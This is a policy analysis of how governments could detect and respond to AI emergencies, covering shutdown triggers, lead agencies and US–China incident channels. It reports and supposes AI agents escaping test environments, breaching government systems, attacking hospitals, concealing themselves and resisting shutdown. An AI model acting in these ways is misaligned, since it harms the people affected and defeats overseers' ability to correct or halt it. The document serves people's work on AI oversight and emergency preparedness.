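Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the power more broadly than the text does, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". If a company's own tests showed that a model could design a new pathogen, the Secretary could not order a shutdown, because nothing would have happened outside testing.

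The bill would require the department, when writing its rules, to consider milder measures for "a credible risk" of an incident. These would give companies the means to act early, but the Secretary could still order action only after an incident.

Planners who prepare for what could happen, rather than what is likely, would object that this puts the trigger in the wrong place. They would argue that a model that can design pathogens could do so much harm that officials should not need to estimate the likelihood before acting. The objection is only partly fair, because concealment and resistance to shutdown are warning signs that can appear before any harm. It is strongest for biological weapons, where the first sign outside a test might be an outbreak.

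A law can hardly let officials act on anything that could happen, so a compromise would be to require stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. Officials with evidence of a credible risk could order a brief, easily reversible restriction, but they could order a full shutdown only after an incident. The restriction would expire within days unless they found more evidence.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* and its first version, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), instead propose requiring developers to write a "national security case" for a frontier AI system before deploying it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident. If a company had claimed that its agents could not get out of a test environment, an escape would count immediately, even if the test was still running. This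 would catch warning signs that legislators had not anticipated, but a company could avoid having to report incidents by claiming very little, so an agency would have to check the cases.

### Eight questions for an international response

Gomez and colleagues, a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, published the most detailed set of triggers in April 2026. Their framework is for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Each incident ends in one of three outcomes: "escalate", which mobilises several countries; "alert", which shares information or offers help; or "discard". Assessors ask eight questions in order:

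1. **Was AI a cause?** If assessors are unsure, they keep the incident under review and gather more evidence.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The framework excludes no field, so this question matters only if a law that uses it does.
3. **Does it meet an immediate trigger?** There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the loss of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
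4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Assessors combine incidents that share a root cause and fall within about 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Harm at either of the top two levels of a five-level scale means escalation.
6. **Is it crossing borders?** Assessors escalate if harm has occurred in at least two countries, or if it is spreading across borders and containing it requires action abroad. They also escalate if the spreading harm is irreversible, and otherwise issue an alert.
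7. **Does permanent damage in one country affect others?** If so, they escalate even if the incident is over.
8. **Was it a near miss?** They issue an alert if the harm would have been severe and other developers' systems might fail in the same way. Otherwise they discard it.

The immediate triggers are modeled on public health rules. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of any case of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, without assessing how serious the outbreak is. Gomez and colleagues want the same automatic rule for AI because a developer can see that its model weights have left its systems but may never learn who was harmed as a result.

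Under the framework, assessors should also start with the worst case that fits the evidence and revise it later. This idea comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when an action has uncertain consequences and might do permanent damage. Assessors can correct a rating that is too high, but if they downgrade an incident too soon, they may lose the chance to contain it.

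The Hugging Face incident came after the paper, but under the framework it would probably have been escalated at the third question. For several days OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own, so it could not have confirmed that it could stop them. Because the question has no exception for tests, officials abroad would have heard about the incident without anyone first having to settle what "structured testing" means.

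The team tested the questions on ten documented incidents, with mixed results. The near-miss question worked best for a flaw in a platform for AI agents and a near miss involving weapons of mass destruction, neither of which had done much harm. The severity question was "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. Neither of the two such incidents reached the top two levels, although one, a mass of sexual deepfakes, prompted investigations in twelve jurisdictions. Both escalated only because they crossed borders. The team also discarded a military incident as out of scope, although the framework excludes no field.

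Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers depend on data that mostly belong to AI developers. Spotting a pattern across several companies would require a central body that receives reports from all of them, and no such body exists.

The framework suits shutdown decisions only in part. An escalation starts a conversation between governments, and a false alarm takes up some of their time. A shutdown order needs stronger evidence because a company can lose its customers over a false alarm. Governments could reasonably use the immediate triggers to decide when to call the lead agency, and a stricter test to decide what it may order.

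### Candidates for lead agency

The main candidates differ on four points. Here "independence" means distance from both AI companies and day-to-day politics.

| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Legal power now | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Strong on cyberattacks and infrastructure, weaker on AI models | Already handles cyber incidents | None specific to halting AI; the Kill Switch Act would create one | Answers to the president; does not exist to promote AI companies |
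| Commerce Department | Strong on frontier models, through CAISI | Its June order worked within hours | Export controls | Answers to the president; also promotes American business |
| State emergency office, as in California | Strong on disasters, some cyber defence | Used to urgent work | Can receive reports but not order a halt | Separate from Washington; answers to a governor |
| Central cabinet office, as in Britain | Strong on coordination, weak on AI | Can settle disputes between departments quickly | Depends on other laws | Closest to political leaders |
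| New regulator | Would have to recruit specialists | Slow to set up, possibly fast afterwards | Only what a new law gives it | Potentially the highest |

Lieu and Moran's choice of Homeland Security makes sense if most AI emergencies first appear as cyberattacks. The required consultation with Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would supply some of the expertise the department lacks, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

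Commerce has the best technical case, which is why Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks. The other three main proposals in Congress would also put a new regulator there. But one department would then both promote an industry and decide when to switch off its products. It could be too lenient with companies it wants to succeed, or use the power to punish one that had fallen out with the administration.

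California's Office of Emergency Services may learn about dangerous unreleased models, like the one involved at Hugging Face, before federal officials do. SB 53 requires large developers to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the office cannot order any action, and a state has limited reach over machines outside its borders.

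There is a good case for having a central cabinet office run the response when an emergency affects hospitals, power and diplomacy at once, because it briefs the head of government, who will end up making the hardest decisions anyway. But the office is a poor choice for deciding whether the evidence meets a legal test, because it also has to protect the government's reputation.

The case for a new regulator rests on what it could do before an emergency. Its inspectors would know the companies and their models, and could look for the patterns across companies that Gomez and colleagues think nobody can see now. Its independence would depend on who can dismiss its leaders and whether its staff expect to work for AI companies later.

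No candidate is best on all four points, so it may be better to divide the work. In the United States, CAISI could judge whether the evidence meets the trigger, Homeland Security could issue the order, and a court could review it within days. In June, the Commerce Department judged the weakness in Anthropic's model, imposed the controls and decided when to lift them. Dividing those decisions would make abuse harder but take longer. The law could therefore let Homeland Security issue a 24-hour order on its own and require CAISI's finding to extend it.

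### Evidence that would favour one design

Governments could compare the candidate agencies directly. Researchers could collect perhaps 40 case files, some from real incidents such as the Medicare breach and some describing ordinary faults, and remove the outcomes. Teams from CISA, CAISI and a state emergency office would each receive the information as it originally arrived and decide whether to act. The researchers would record how long each team took, how many dangerous cases it missed and how many harmless systems it halted. If CAISI's team was much more accurate, that would support giving the decision to a technical regulator. If all the teams were equally accurate, the choice should depend on speed and legal power. Researchers could also use the files to compare triggers, by counting how many of the dangerous cases each trigger would have caught and how early.

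California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will provide some evidence about triggers. If it contains almost no reports from a year in which several companies disclosed breakouts, the requirement that somebody die or be injured is probably too strict. Thousands of trivial reports under a broader law elsewhere would favour a narrower definition, or a regulator with enough staff to read them.

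## Whether one country can act alone

AI emergencies can easily cross borders. In the Medicare breach, an American company's agent entered an Australian government system, and Australia found out only because the company sent an email. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "no nation can manage this alone". The British government used a similar argument against a kill switch. If Amodei and the British government are right, national preparation might achieve little.

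A country can carry out some parts of a response alone, but not others. In a hypothetical case, a Californian company's model has escaped to rented machines in Singapore and is attacking hospitals in Brazil.

| Task | What Brazil can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep treating patients | Switch to backup systems and paper records | Nothing |
| Block the attack | Disconnect hospitals, block known addresses | News of the addresses the agent moves to |
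| Get an early warning | Very little | A report from the developer, the cloud provider or their governments |
| Work out what is attacking | Collect evidence from its own networks | The developer, which can recognise its model |
| Halt the system | Switch off copies on Brazilian machines | Singapore, for the machines there |

Brazil's own preparations would largely decide how many patients came to harm in the first few days, but they would not end the attack.

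What a country can do alone also depends on which country it is. The US export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline for customers everywhere, without any other government's consent. Singapore could switch off the machines on its territory. A country that has neither the developer nor the machines can only protect itself. Even the United States could not withdraw a Chinese open-weight model.

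A country may also need foreign technology to protect itself. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the attempt. The team used an open-source Chinese model instead. A government could avoid that problem without a treaty by arranging access to suitable models for its responders and testing them before an emergency.

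### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Early warning, attribution and halting a system abroad all require cooperation between countries. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the British think tank Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues set out a plan for it. They argue that binding global rules are close to impossible for now, because the United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential model weights and training processes to outsiders. A crisis might briefly make leaders willing to cooperate, so the team wants governments to prepare agreements and institutions in advance.

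The argument rests mainly on three earlier crises:

- **The 2007–08 financial crisis** hit all the major economies at once, and experts understood how it spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments went on to create the Financial Stability Board and agree stricter rules for banks.
- **WannaCry**, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Companies and officials shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain reformed its handling of cyber crises, but little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction.
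- **COVID-19** killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization could not enforce a common response.

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting cooperation when its cause is clear, it harms all major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

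An AI emergency might meet few of these conditions. If an American model attacked hospitals in one country, other governments would have reason to blame the United States, and they might not believe that the model had acted on its own. RAND's players faced the same attribution problem. In that respect, an AI emergency looks more like COVID-19 than a banking crisis. This makes a disaster less likely to bring countries together, which is a stronger reason to build trust beforehand.

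Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements in advance, settling their scope and main obligations but leaving the hardest questions, such as how to share the costs, until countries are ready to sign. The model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full American-led draft existed years before the politics allowed countries to adopt it. Chatham House also recommends regular contact between technical experts in different countries, and private back-channels between decision-makers, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Allied countries would also form rapid-response teams, probably through the international network of AI safety institutes, and investigate major incidents together so that they could name the cause jointly.

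The Kigali example shows that a good draft can still be adopted after a long wait, but not that governments could adopt one during an emergency. Most of a treaty's effects would come after the emergency. On the first night, an engineer in Singapore who already knows her counterpart in California would probably be more useful than a treaty. Response teams of allies are easier to set up than a global team, but they would leave out China, where some of the models and machines are.

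### The scientists' call for emergency institutions

In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a statement, they warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and called for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions.

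The scientists proposed that each country have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks, and that an international body bring these authorities together. The body would ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of measures, including registering models, disclosing information about them and setting "tripwires" that would require action. The scientists wanted states to agree on all this regardless of when dangerous systems arrived, which is close to possibilistic planning.

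No such international body exists. The closest is the network of AI safety institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since tested models together. China was not a founding member, and in 2026 Chatham House was still recommending that the network take on a formal role in crises. Governments have done more about incident reporting, including the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026, but there is no public evidence that the scientists' statement led to it.

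### What the United States and China have agreed

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened experts for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* says these talks helped lay the groundwork for official ones in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva delegations were mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on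 AI.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In public, however, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote before his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The summit nevertheless produced a written commitment from both governments to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and establish a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it "AI". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026),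 the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's term.

Neither statement defines an incident, which is a bigger problem than the disagreement over the name. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments knows who would answer if a Chinese official called about an escaped model, or whether that person could get a cloud provider to act.

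Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), as well as to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of that meeting differ:

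- **Trump** spoke of "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.
- **China's account** was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).
- **Bessent** said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

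Bessent's version is the most specific, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" is weaker than "under control". An officer who approves a long list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. None of the three versions covers what either country would do if people lost control of a system.

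A less noticed promise from September, to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the Chinese and US armed forces, might help as much in an emergency. China's Foreign Ministry announced the plan, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but if an escaped system attacked military networks, the most urgent task might be to persuade the other side that nobody had ordered the attack.

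### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

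The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU are all members. But its declarations are not binding, and Trump was still rejecting global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In July, China also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Many developing countries in the G20 may share this worry, so Burnham will probably have to offer them access to AI as well as rules.

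Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order would also put Britain in the awkward position of asking other countries to disclose AI incidents before requiring its own developers to report them.

The table shows how far each arrangement had got by early December 2026.

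| Arrangement | Written text | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Short passage in each government's September statement | Officials met in September, with another round due in November |
| US–China incident channel | One sentence in each September statement | None publicly known |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | None published | None publicly known |
| "Minimum guardrails" | None published | None publicly known |
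| Manchester Compact | British announcement of its aims | Not yet agreed |

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have solved a similar problem before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and threaten another state's safety, the country must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any states that the accident might physically affect. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by measurements and forecasts that help its neighbours protect people. Each member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

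The US–China channel has no public equivalent of any of these details. The two governments could copy most of them in a few pages, perhaps defining an incident by the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose.

The comparison with nuclear accidents fails on detection, though. Other countries can detect radiation, so a government that hides a serious accident has a fair chance of being caught. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, although Russia denied that an accident had happened there. An escaped AI model leaves no comparable physical trace across borders, and investigators who find a copy may not be able to tell whose it is.

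Reporting an AI incident can also harm a country more than reporting a reactor accident. News of a reactor accident gives a rival little of value, but a warning that an unreleased model has escaped would reveal that the model exists and is good at escaping, and might prompt foreign spies to look for a copy. Governments will be tempted to delay the warning until they have contained the model. They could reduce the temptation by agreeing that a first alert need only include what the recipient needs to defend itself, such as the addresses the system is using and the flaws it exploits.

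Chatham House attributes the success of nuclear cooperation after Chernobyl partly to the IAEA, which gave countries a place to negotiate. AI has no comparable agency. A government also usually knows where its reactors are and hears quickly when one fails, whereas AI incidents happen inside private companies, which may not notice them for weeks. A notification treaty between the United States and Australia would have brought the Medicare warning sooner only if OpenAI had first told the US government, and no American law clearly required the company to do so. Countries that want warnings from abroad therefore have an interest in each other's reporting laws.
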